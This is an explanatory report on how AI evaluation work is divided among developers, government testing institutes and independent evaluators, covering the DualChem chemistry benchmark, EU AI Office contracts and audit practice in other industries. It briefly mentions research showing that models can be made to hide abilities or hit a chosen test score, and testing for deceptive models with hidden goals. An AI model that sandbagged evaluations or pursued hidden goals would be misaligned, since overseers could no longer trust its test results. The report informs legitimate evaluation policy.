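# Who should write AI tests and who should run them: governments, independent evaluators and shared testing infrastructure

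## What an AI evaluation consists of, and who does each part

AI evaluation measures what an AI model can do and how it tends to behave. Developers, the companies that build the models, evaluate them before and after release. So do government institutes, nonprofits, universities and commercial testing firms. The results influence whether a developer releases a model, what safeguards it adds, and whether a government agency or business buys it.

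Different bodies can write an AI test, run it, and decide whether the result is alarming. A government, for example, can write a test that somebody else runs. People who work on AI policy disagree about who should do each part, and particularly about how much the state should do itself.

### The basic terms

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation broadly, as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI model or system, or of the organisation operating it. The term "benchmark" is narrower and means a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. But *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks. It notes in a footnote that others call this a benchmark.

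*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) points out that machine-learning researchers have conventionally treated evaluation and benchmarking as the same thing. This habit causes problems. A fixed list of questions cannot capture how real users behave. As models improve, they all come to score near the top, and the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Test questions also leak into training data, so a model scores well because it has already seen the answers. The usual defence against this leak, called contamination, is a held-out test set, whose questions the owner keeps secret.

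Other kinds of evaluation fill some of the gaps. In red-teaming, testers attack a model to find ways around its safeguards. In a human uplift study, researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who have only, say, an internet search. Benchmarks remain common. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the American standards agency about its draft guide, recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

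An audit goes beyond testing a model. The auditor systematically checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard, often using non-public evidence such as training records, staff interviews or board minutes. For example, a benchmark can show that a model answers chemistry questions well, while an auditor might also check whether the developer has switched on the chemistry filter it advertises.

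The test harness is the software, including its settings, that gives the model the questions and records its answers. A well-known example is Inspect, which the British government's testing institute provides for free. Elicitation means bringing out the most a model can do through better prompts, extra tools, further training or repeated attempts, and it can change a score considerably.

### One benchmark from start to finish

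In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compare nine industries by dividing any audit or evaluation into three steps: developing the method, collecting evidence with it, and judging the evidence and writing a report. For brevity, they leave out what happens after the report. They also leave out the choice of which risk to test for, which somebody has usually made before the method is developed. Adding these two stages gives five jobs: deciding what is worth measuring, writing the test, running it, judging the result and acting on it.

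Suppose officials in some country worry that an AI model could help someone with a little laboratory training make a toxic chemical.

That worry is too vague to test. Someone has to work out a risk model, which is an account of how the harm would come about, and then turn it into specific questions that a test could plausibly answer. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, counts this as part of developing an evaluation, but it is a separate decision and a different body can make it. If the officials' advisers believe that amateurs mostly fail because they cannot work out what went wrong in a lab experiment, the test should measure troubleshooting. Advisers with a different theory would want a different benchmark, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

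A government can choose which dangers to test for, and may have intelligence about real plots to inform that choice. A developer makes the choice when it lists the dangers it will test for in its safety policy. A nonprofit evaluator, a testing company or a university can make it by publishing a benchmark that others adopt.

Next, chemists write the questions, say 300 of them. They describe failed experiments, using harmless reactions in place of dangerous ones, and ask what went wrong. Some questions are multiple choice. For those that need a written answer, the chemists also write a rubric, which states what a good answer must contain. Because a model's score means little without a human score for comparison, they give the same questions to a group of working chemists, and then keep the questions secret.

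Thurnherr and colleagues describe four possible arrangements for the chemists writing the test. A government institute can write it alone, which protects secrets and keeps the test independent of developers but uses a lot of public resources. The institute can also hire a specialist company to work alongside it, which adds expertise but requires more coordination. A university department or nonprofit can write the test on a grant, with more freedom to experiment but less public control over quality. Finally, the developer can write it cheaply and expertly, but it would be testing its own product. Much of the work on tests for biological risk needs no security clearance, Thurnherr and colleagues note, because the questions can target non-sensitive skills such as troubleshooting. The invented chemistry benchmark also targets non-sensitive skills.

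Running the test is largely an engineering job. The tester connects the model to the harness, decides whether the safeguards stay on, and adjusts the prompts until the model performs as well as it can. According to the International Network, one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation is adjusting the prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. Its guide suggests splitting the questions into three sets. For the chemistry benchmark, that could mean 5 questions for a first look, 225 for tuning and 70 held back for the final score. The harness then puts those 70 to the model and logs everything. A second language model can grade the written answers against the rubric, as long as humans check a sample of its grades.

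The developer can do all this on an unreleased model, on its own computers. A government institute, a nonprofit evaluator or a testing company can do it before release if the developer chooses to give them access or the law requires it to. A university may have to wait for the public version.

Somebody then has to judge the result. Suppose the model gets 49 of the 70 questions right, or 70%, where the human chemists averaged 65%. With so few questions, it is hard to tell whether the model is better at troubleshooting than a chemist. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is about 5.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly 59% to 81%, and the human score is well inside it. The model may also have refused questions it could have answered, and skill with harmless reactions may not carry over to dangerous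 ones. According to Stein and colleagues, whoever judges the result also decides whether to call for more tests or for corrective measures.

Any of the five kinds of body could judge the results, whether or not it ran the test. For example, a university could run the 70 questions and give the logs to a government panel to judge.

The next step is acting on the report. The developer can hold the model back, add a filter for chemistry questions, or decide that the risk is tolerable and release it anyway. A government can order a change if it has the legal power to do so; otherwise it can advise the developer and decline to buy the model. Nonprofit evaluators, testing companies and universities can do little more than publish their findings, if their agreement with the developer allows it.

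### The main bodies

The American government's AI testing body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, was re-established as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its staff also answered informally to the White House. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and to lead unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, including chemical weapons. The mandate listed there does not include the power to stop a release.

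Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after their release, and it developed the Inspect software.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the one with enforcement powers. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, it may evaluate a general-purpose model itself, or the Commission may appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission may also request access to the model, including its source code. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office can also require a developer to reduce a risk, and it can impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act enforcement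 phase begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

The organisations outside government include METR, a nonprofit best known for measuring how well models carry out long tasks on their own. It accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses a good deal of free model access, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU AI Office. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, such as the pursuit of hidden goals. Scale AI is a company that supplies training data to developers and also builds benchmarks and ranks models on them. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, promotes audits of developers by outside bodies. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, works there.

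### How much of the model an evaluator sees

The chemistry benchmark needs very little access to the model. A tester sends in questions and reads the answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access.

With grey-box access, the tester also sees some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. On a multiple-choice question, that shows whether a model that answered wrongly gave the right answer almost as high a probability as the one it chose, or a much lower one. White-box access covers everything, including the network's internal activity as it works and the ability to train the model further. A tester could then train the model to stop refusing requests, as a thief with a stolen copy might, and measure how much chemistry it can still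 do.

The borders between access levels are a little fuzzy. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, their "chain of thought", before they answer. Charnock and colleagues say black-box access can include seeing this reasoning, whereas Brundage and colleagues class seeing it as grey-box access.

Besides access to the model, Charnock and colleagues say an evaluator needs information about it (how the developer trained it, what the developer's own tests found) and time. Evaluators often get little information or time. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. At the top of Charnock and colleagues' scale, an evaluator gets more than 20 working days. A week is enough to put 300 questions to a model, but it leaves little time to notice that the prompts were poor, fix them and start again.

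Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Deeper access makes it easier to steal a model or work out how it was built, and someone on the developer's staff has to support the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards already familiar in other industries could probably handle both problems. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

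### Why developers' own tests are not thought enough

A developer has more access to its model than anyone else, and usually more expertise. If nothing else mattered, developers could test their own models and publish the scores.

A developer that tests its own model has a conflict of interest because it is also trying to sell the model. In the chemistry benchmark example, a developer with a launch date picks the questions, decides how hard to push the model for its best answers, and then decides whether a score of 70% is worrying. It could defend each choice, and each could lean slightly towards release without anyone lying. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. A developer could also manipulate the results deliberately. Thurnherr and colleagues cite research showing that a model can be made to hide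 specific abilities or to hit a chosen score on a test.

Even honest developers may not foresee everything their model could do to the outside world, and close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This is decent evidence that outsiders catch problems insiders miss, but not that the developers were hiding anything. The argument about incentives rests more on reasoning and on experience in other industries than on documented cheating in AI.

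Readers of a developer's results can't easily tell the difference, because they rarely learn the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. Customers may not be free to check for themselves. Ho and colleagues describe an AI start-up whose draft licence barred a leading law school from any "test or review" of the product. The clause was removed only after last-minute negotiations.

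None of this shows who should do the testing instead. Outside evaluators can have conflicts of interest too, especially when the developer chooses and pays them.

### Three ways to divide the work

Three arrangements dominate the debate. In one, the evaluator would need a government licence or similar recognition. Supporters call such a body an independent verification organisation (IVO). The table omits who acts on the result because that depends on the powers the law grants.

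| Arrangement | Who decides what matters | Who writes the test | Who runs it | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government benchmarks, independent evaluators | Government | Government, alone or with contractors | Independent evaluator | Independent evaluator, using the government's scoring rule |
| Government testing | Government | Government | Government | Government |
| Licensed private evaluators | Government, by setting goals | Licensed evaluator | Licensed evaluator | Licensed evaluator, under government oversight |

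## The case for governments setting the benchmarks and independent evaluators running them

Suppose a government decides which dangers or abilities matter, commissions a benchmark for them, and leaves independent evaluators to run it on the models. The argument for dividing the work this way has six premises:

1. Choosing what to test AI for is a public decision, so an accountable government should make it.
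2. Buyers and officials can compare models only if every model takes the same test.
3. Developers work towards whatever popular benchmarks measure, so a government that commissions a benchmark can steer research.
4. Evaluators outside government have scarce skills and can change their methods faster than an agency can.
5. Several evaluators can check one another's results.
6. No single body should hold too much power over AI.

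Premises 1 to 3 are reasons for a government to set the benchmark, and premises 4 to 6 are reasons for somebody else to run it. People who favour some version of this arrangement want different things from it and rarely rely on all six premises.

### Who wants this, and why

In *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025), an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Krier and Wang propose a federal office that would use benchmarks to speed up science. The office, called TELOS (Targeted Evaluations for Long-term Objectives in Science), would pick problems that companies neglect because the returns are distant or hard to capture. Outside grantees would build and run the benchmarks, and the office would endorse them and host public leaderboards.

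The proposal's main example is clinical trials. Nearly 90% of promising drugs fail, often after huge investment, and no company has a reason to build a shared dataset that would help everyone predict the failures. TELOS could pay a consortium to assemble anonymised records of past trials. TELOS would then challenge developers to predict, from early data, which drugs will succeed in Phase III, the large late-stage trials. IFP suggests a one-year pilot with about ten programme managers and five evaluations, which would cost $5 million per evaluation plus $25 million to run the office.

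The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the ARC-AGI benchmarks, wants public support for organisations like itself. *Benchmarks Matter*, its set of recommendations for the White House's AI Action Plan, proposes a benchmarking hub inside NIST or another agency. The hub's staff would maintain a portfolio of benchmarks, coordinate their use across government and report regularly to policymakers. Outside organisations would supply much of the expertise, in a partnership like those the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, use to fund AI research. Under this plan the government would mostly select and support benchmarks that others have designed.

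Brundage and colleagues focus more on who does the checking. They want an auditing system that is "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen". The government would set minimum requirements for auditors' independence and competence, accredit or supervise them, and punish negligent or misleading audits, but the auditors would define their own metrics and criteria. Brundage and colleagues therefore support only premises 4 and 6, and their argument supports licensed private evaluators at least as well as it supports government benchmarks.

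Scale AI comes closest to making the whole argument. Its *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes that the government name the risks it cares about, that outside evaluators build and run the tests, and that the government interpret the results. The company, which would be one of the evaluators, thinks this could start immediately, without new laws or agencies. Here the government would set the benchmark only in the sense of choosing which risks to test, because the evaluators would write the tests.

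### Why a government should choose the test

Deciding to spend money on a chemistry benchmark rather than a benchmark for bad medical advice is a judgment about which harms matter most. Chemists can judge which questions are hard, but they have no special authority to decide that chemical weapons deserve the money. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) makes a similar point about developers. Somebody has to decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and these decisions affect how safe a model turns out to be. She argues that developers in Europe still make them partly by their own criteria.

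She doesn't conclude that governments should make these choices, though. She wants a public taxonomy that would make developers' choices visible while leaving them free to choose. So even if these choices are value judgments, premise 1 needs a further argument that the state should make them. That argument is easiest to defend where the harm falls on people who never chose to use the model. IFP adds the more practical reason that civil servants know things about power grids, supply chains and similar national problems that a developer would struggle to find out. But a government can also choose badly, or for political reasons.

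Developers' own reports support the case for a common testing standard. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software problems. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of them, and OpenAI has reported scores on a subset of 477. Google averaged ten attempts for Gemini 3, while Anthropic has averaged five attempts for some models and 25 for another. People compared the resulting scores even though the models also had different tools available.

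But these developers ran the same benchmark in different ways. A government that wants comparable scores therefore has to specify the tools, the settings and the number of attempts as well as the questions. The more it specifies, the less freedom evaluators have to adapt, which puts premises 2 and 4 in tension. As a compromise, evaluators could report two scores, one under fixed settings and one under whatever settings get the best performance from the model.

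Benchmarks are also more useful if they are public. Executive Order 14409 provides for a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which the American government will use to define a "covered frontier model". Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, calls this a good first step but wants CAISI to publish a tier of evaluations alongside the classified ones. Taylor, who helped set up the American testing body in 2023 and now runs an AI company, argues that federal agencies could then refuse to buy AI systems that lack evidence from the public tests, including what the tester checked, how they checked it, and how uncertain the results are.

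His precedent is FIPS 140, a standard for encryption products, under which NIST has run a validation programme since 1995. NIST sets the requirements, accredited private laboratories test products against them, and government reviewers check the laboratories' reports before issuing a certificate. Supporters want a very similar arrangement for AI. Taylor also responds to the worry that publishing a test shows adversaries what to evade, noting that the algorithms that protect federal systems are public. The analogy is weaker here, because knowing how a good encryption algorithm works doesn't help anyone break it, while a developer that knows a benchmark's questions can train a model on them.

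Protein folding supports premise 3, that benchmarks steer research. A long-running competition called CASP gave researchers a trusted way to tell whether a prediction method worked, and Google DeepMind relied on it to show that AlphaFold did. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, is weaker evidence. When it came out in 2024, no model scored above 2%. IFP reports a top score of 25% a few months later, and by September 2026 models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). But models were getting better at nearly everything over those years, so it is hard to say how much of this improvement the benchmark caused.

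Steering developers with a benchmark can do harm when the benchmark measures something dangerous. If developers improve whatever a popular leaderboard ranks, a leaderboard for making nerve agents would lead them to build models that are better at it. A government could instead rank models on how well they refuse, but it would still need to measure the underlying ability, preferably without making it a contest. Premise 3 is therefore a good argument for the science benchmarks that Krier and Wang have in mind, but a weak one for the safety tests that Scale AI wants to build.

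### Why somebody else should run it

Brundage and colleagues accept that governments can test models well, citing pre-release testing by UK AISI and CAISI, but doubt that they can do it at scale. Most governments struggle to recruit and retain enough specialists, and to keep up when developers change how they build models. Thurnherr and colleagues add that agencies tend to be cautious with taxpayers' money, while start-ups depend on taking financial risks. They also worry that a testing institute could lose its budget, leaving a country that relied on it alone with nobody to do the work.

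Moving the work from an agency to a nonprofit doesn't create more specialists. If only a few dozen people can write a good virology test, the move just changes who employs them. It may still help, because outside evaluators can pay more, hire foreigners more easily and work for several governments at once. But that makes premise 4 a claim about employers, which a government could weaken by fixing its hiring rules.

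On concentration of power, Brundage and colleagues argue that governments will control regulation, enforcement and national security policy whatever happens. Giving most of the auditing to private bodies spreads the job among institutions that have different incentives and fail in different ways. An official who wanted to punish or protect a developer would then need the cooperation of people outside the government. This safeguard is weaker if the government also writes the benchmark, because evaluators who may only run the official test can report the score honestly and still miss whatever officials preferred not to test.

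### Which tests suit which writers

A government that sets a benchmark still has to find someone to write it. The four options that Thurnherr and colleagues describe (a government institute, an institute working with contractors, outsiders on grants, or the developer) also affect the supply of evaluators differently. If a government institute does everything itself, outsiders get no work to learn from. Grants build outside expertise and let several groups attempt the same test, so that one can replicate another's result. Joint work between an institute and contractors falls between these two and still allows the use of classified information. If developers write the tests, a government can require them to build particular ones or to devote part of their budget or computing power to evaluation research.

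To choose among these, the memo proposes first finding out who can write the test, then asking which of them could work quickly and is independent enough given how bad the harm would be. If the fastest candidate has a conflict of interest, officials should ask whether they would notice a test that didn't work, and how soon.

Four of the memo's criteria concern the risk and four concern the method. The table applies them to two tests. The first, which Thurnherr and colleagues discuss, is a human uplift study in biology that uses unclassified information. The second is an invented consumer-safety test.

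| Criterion | Can a chatbot help a novice towards a biological weapon? | Does a chatbot give parents safe doses of children's medicines? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Rare: few people write good biosecurity tests | Common among pharmacists |
| Secret information | Little or none | None |
| Urgency | High if harm could come soon and no adequate test exists | High if many parents already rely on chatbots |
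| Incentive to prevent the harm | Weak for developers, because most victims would be outsiders | Stronger, because the victims' parents are customers |
| Access to the model | Ordinary access, unless the developer will release the model's weights | Ordinary access |
| Cost | Fairly low, according to Thurnherr and colleagues | Low |
| Skill with the method | Designing studies with human volunteers | Writing questions and a rubric |
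| Ease of checking | Moderate: another group can repeat the study | High: any pharmacist can check the answers |

For the biology test, Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that public bodies fund several outside groups, and perhaps also require developers to build tests that others can verify. But they think government institutes should write a test of detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons in-house, because it might need classified information and full access to the model.

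Their cost estimate for the uplift study may be too low, because somebody has to recruit volunteers and supervise them as they work with and without the model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran such a study with novices, using several models and biology benchmarks. Staff from Scale AI, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley worked on it.

The medicine test needs much less from the state. A consumer organisation or a pharmacy school could write it on a small grant, and even a developer could write a decent one, since a bad answer key would be easy to spot. The government would mainly decide that the question was worth asking and make sure somebody published the results. But the criteria aren't weighted, and Thurnherr and colleagues say their framework isn't a detailed algorithm, so two officials could apply it to a harder case and disagree.

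### DualChem

The clearest American example so far is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that appeared in October 2026. It was the first benchmark to come out of a research agreement that Scale AI signed in February 2025 with the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI.

Scale asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, describes the rest of the work. CAISSI and other government experts advised on the benchmark's scope and question categories. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote 600 questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. The questions cover molecule design, synthesis, purification, validation and information management. They are deliberately ambiguous, so they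 could come from a student struggling with an experiment or from someone planning a poisoning. Scale then ran the benchmark on more than 30 models.

The models answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% on dual-use chemistry tasks without a model and about 48% with one.

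That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show what a complete amateur could do. Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that her team wanted to study how much help a "novice" gets, but a chemistry graduate is a fairly advanced one. Graduates with a model also scored about the same as the average model scored alone. If the two sets of tasks were equally hard, the graduates added little of their own.

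The other findings concern the models' safeguards. Models frequently recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose but answered it anyway. Their ratings of how serious the risk was agreed only weakly with those of human experts. Sehwag had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

These numbers don't settle how much assistance is too much, because refusing every ambiguous question would make a model useless to chemistry students, while answering every one would help some people who shouldn't have help. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the findings and make the policy decisions. The government chose the subject, helped with the outline and kept the final judgment, while Scale organised the writing of the test and ran it.

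DualChem is weak evidence that this arrangement can produce benchmarks quickly. The first benchmark came twenty months after the agreement, though some of that time may have been spent setting up the partnership. Fenkell says Scale could easily repeat the exercise in any field the government cares about. A second benchmark would be a fairer test of the arrangement's speed.

### The European contracts

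The EU AI Office is buying outside help on a broader front. In its call for tenders, European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the Commission divided the work into six lots. Five cover particular risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive hacking
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- "sociotechnical" risks, meaning risks that arise from how AI and society interact

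The sixth lot pays for software, cloud computing and methods for testing models that act as agents. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the whole tender at €9.08 million, roughly what IFP would spend on two benchmarks. The post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M here* puts the weapons lot at €1.8 million and the hacking lot at €2 million.

Besides writing questions, the contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how each harm might happen and what level of risk should cause concern. They build new evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission, fit existing public benchmarks into the same framework, and draft a standard procedure and reporting template. They also carry out red-teaming and uplift studies on request. The AI Office keeps the power to enforce the law, but outsiders help it decide what to measure. This is nearly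 the reverse of the DualChem arrangement, in which the government's main contribution was choosing the subject.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the consortium for the weapons lot. Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, with three subcontractors, and the work will take three years (FAR.AI, 2026, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). SecureBio will adapt its existing tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones to fill gaps, and measure how human experts score (SecureBio, 2026). The consultancy Technopolis Group leads the work on sociotechnical risks, which runs to the end of 2028. It earlier helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, so the same firm has worked on the rules and on the tests that will help enforce them. In November 2026, Woollacott (2026) reported in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium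 for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* that Capgemini, a large IT consultancy, would lead an EU consortium on AI safety and hacking risks.

This looks like a healthy number of organisations, which matters for premise 5, but the biology specialists overlap. SecureBio had already won a contract from CAISI to develop biological evaluations before it won the European one, and its staff wrote the uplift study with Scale's. If American and European officials both find that a model is safe, they may be relying partly on the same few people's idea of a dangerous biology question. Two evaluators running the same test can catch mistakes in how it is run, but a government needs a second group of test writers, who disagree with the first about something, to catch mistakes in the test itself.

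### The crash-test comparison

People who want independent AI testing often point to Euro NCAP, which has rated the safety of new cars in Europe since 1997. Its member governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups agree on a detailed test procedure, and specialist laboratories crash the cars. No law requires manufacturers to get a rating, but they take ratings seriously because good ones sell cars.

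Manufacturers initially attacked the tests as so severe that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Euro NCAP has since tightened the procedure several times, and it says ratings from different periods are not comparable. Setting a fixed public target and testing every car against it in the same way led an entire industry to build towards that target. This is better evidence for premises 2 and 3 than anything yet available from AI.

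The comparison with car crash ratings works well for some AI tests and poorly for others. Car buyers care about crash ratings because they could be hurt in a crash, and parents might care in the same way about a rating for advice on medicines. Hardly anyone will choose a chatbot because it is bad at helping other people make chemical weapons, so a government would need to use its own purchasing power or the law to make developers act on the results of that kind of test. A crash test also closely resembles a real crash, while several steps separate a good score on 600 chemistry questions from a poisoning. Finally, anyone can buy a car and crash-test it, but an evaluator who wants to test a model before its release has to get it from the developer.

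### Evaluators that also sell to developers

The obvious objection to DualChem is that Scale AI has a conflict of interest when a government hires it to measure AI developers. It sells training data to developers and advertises that it has worked with the leading ones since 2023. In June 2025, Meta, which builds its own models, bought 49% of the company.

The worry could mean several things. Scale might go easy on its customers by writing gentler questions or softening the report. It might unintentionally give them an unfair advantage if its secret test questions got into the training data it also produces. Or it might exaggerate the danger, because an alarmed government will order more benchmarks. DualChem's published findings don't make the developers look good, which is weak evidence against the first possibility but not against the others.

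One response is to ban such companies from the work. A serious drawback, as Thurnherr and colleagues point out, is that much of the expertise and data for writing evaluations is in the private sector. A government could hire only nonprofits, but many of them depend on developers for access to models, and sometimes for money. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications and independence to expect of outside evaluators, and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Brundage and colleagues would require evaluators to disclose their financial relationships and make staff wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. Governments should insist on disclosure because it takes little effort, but it only gives readers a reason to be suspicious.

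Making Scale's work easy to check is more useful. The government is the customer for DualChem, chose the subject and will judge the results, so Scale doesn't need a developer's approval to finish the job. The remaining concern is that Scale both organised the writing of the questions and ran the test. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale made sure the models had never seen the questions, but outsiders can't yet verify this.

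CAISSI could test that claim fairly cheaply by commissioning 100 fresh questions from chemists with no connection to Scale and running them on the same models. Harder questions might lower every model's score, but if the scores of Scale's customers fell much further than everybody else's, the customers probably had some advantage on the original benchmark. With 100 questions, the standard error of a score is about 5 percentage points, so the comparison would detect only a large advantage. A second evaluator could rerun the original 600 questions at the same time to check the scores that Scale reported.

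## The case for governments running the tests themselves

A government could test models with its own staff instead of paying one company to test them and another to check the work. Supporters argue that a state body can use secret information, doesn't depend on developers' fees, and can have legal powers that private evaluators lack. They add that officials learn to judge AI tests only by running some themselves.

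### What a government tester has

Secret information matters most for tests about attacks. Someone testing whether a model could help sabotage a power station would want to know what hostile groups have already tried and why it failed. Intelligence agencies may know, but they won't disclose it in a call for tenders. Stein and colleagues point out that the results can be dangerous too, because a test that finds flaws in a very capable model may show people how to misuse it.

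The argument about fees is weaker than it looks. Evaluators that developers choose and pay have an incentive to be lenient, because they want to be hired again, which government staff don't have. But a government can also remove this incentive by choosing and paying a private evaluator itself, as the European Commission does. Stein and colleagues call such evaluators "publicly-appointed" and think they could be highly independent, although many now have conflicts of interest, for example because they also sell consulting.

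The same is largely true of legal powers. The European Commission can use its powers through experts it appoints as well as through its own staff. CAISI depends on developers' consent, and the White House's framework for testing frontier models is also voluntary, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Still, a legislature would probably be more willing to require a developer to open its model to a government agency than to a firm that might work for a competitor next year.

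Expertise is harder to buy. An official who has never tried to get the best out of a model can't easily tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or the evaluator's poor prompts. Companies with inside access don't always share what they learn, either. Stein and colleagues cite oil companies' research on climate change and the information that auditors withheld in the Enron scandal.

They also found that public bodies overseeing aviation, medical products and nuclear cybersecurity learned from continued access to information. What they learned let these bodies standardise their guidelines and, over time, leave more of the auditing to private firms. If AI follows the same course, one reason for governments to run tests now is that it would let them run fewer later.

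### How nine other industries divide the work

Stein and colleagues looked for evidence in industries that have had audits for much longer than AI has. They began with sectors that governments class as critical infrastructure, kept those that innovate quickly, as measured by patents, and picked a typical product or security system in each. Eight of the nine cases are American: civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, securities ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's system of audits for large online platforms.

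For each case they scored "criticality", which has four parts. They had no direct measure of any of them, so they used stand-ins:

- **Uncertainty about the risk:** the length of the relevant international standards, and the share still under development
- **Possible harm to outsiders:** the impact and likelihood of a related accident in a national risk register
- **Cost of verification:** how invasive the tests are, from checking a company's reasoning on paper to experiments in real use
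- **Sensitivity of the information:** the strictest secrecy rules that apply to it

They rated each part low, medium or high. They also rated market concentration, because a public body can more easily audit a few large companies than thousands of small ones. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. For AI they assumed six developers, two with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5% each, which gives 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875, a score they count as high. Nuclear power scores 1,500 and radio equipment 557.

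Finally, they ranked the industries by criticality and concentration, and compared the rankings with how much of the work public bodies do in developing the audit, collecting evidence, judging it, and checking any private auditors. Public bodies tended to do more where criticality and concentration were high. Four of the cases show the contrast.

| | Civil aircraft | Nuclear cybersecurity | Radio devices | Company accounts |
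|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risk | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Possible harm to outsiders | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Cost of verification | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Sensitivity of the information | High | High | High | Medium |
| Market concentration | High | High | Low | Low |
| Who does the auditing | Public bodies take a large part in every step | Public bodies judge the evidence and collect it with the operators | Private auditors collect and judge the evidence | Private auditors do most of it |

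An accident at a nuclear plant could be catastrophic for people who had nothing to do with running it, and there are few enough operators for a government to inspect them directly. A faulty radio device does much less harm, and there are too many kinds of device for an agency to test them all, so American regulators check the private auditors of these devices instead.

Some of the scores are inconsistent. Stein and colleagues give radio devices the same high sensitivity rating as aircraft because export controls cover both, but they also say that private auditors check radio devices partly because the information is less sensitive. They rate cybersecurity for defence contractors as highly concentrated, with an index of 176, but medical devices as unconcentrated, with a higher index of 191. Correcting a few scores wouldn't remove the contrast between nuclear plants and radio devices, but it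 might change the order of the cases in the middle. Even in aviation, the government doesn't do everything itself, since the Federal Aviation Administration delegates some checks to organisations it oversees.

### Which AI tests would go to the government

From these cases Stein and colleagues derive three steps for deciding who should run an audit or test:

1. Decide how critical it is. If the risk is severe or poorly understood, or the test is costly or involves sensitive information, a public body or an evaluator that it appoints should do the work. Developers should choose their own evaluators only where people understand the risk well and the procedure is standard.
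2. Ask who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skills and access. A large volume of work that needs no sensitive information favours private firms.
3. Choose the kind of evaluator that best fits the first two answers.

A private evaluator could run the invented chemistry benchmark described earlier, since putting 70 questions to a model and marking the answers is a standard black-box test. The government, or specialists it had picked, would retrain the model to stop refusing and then measure how far it can help with a real weapon, because that work needs deep access and produces dangerous results.

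Stein and colleagues reach the same mixed conclusion for AI in general. They want public bodies directly involved in tests that concern critical risks such as national security, require grey-box or white-box access, and involve sensitive information. They would leave standard benchmarks, audits of how a developer manages risk, and most security audits to private firms under public oversight. Even this partial role might require hundreds of government staff in a country like the United States.

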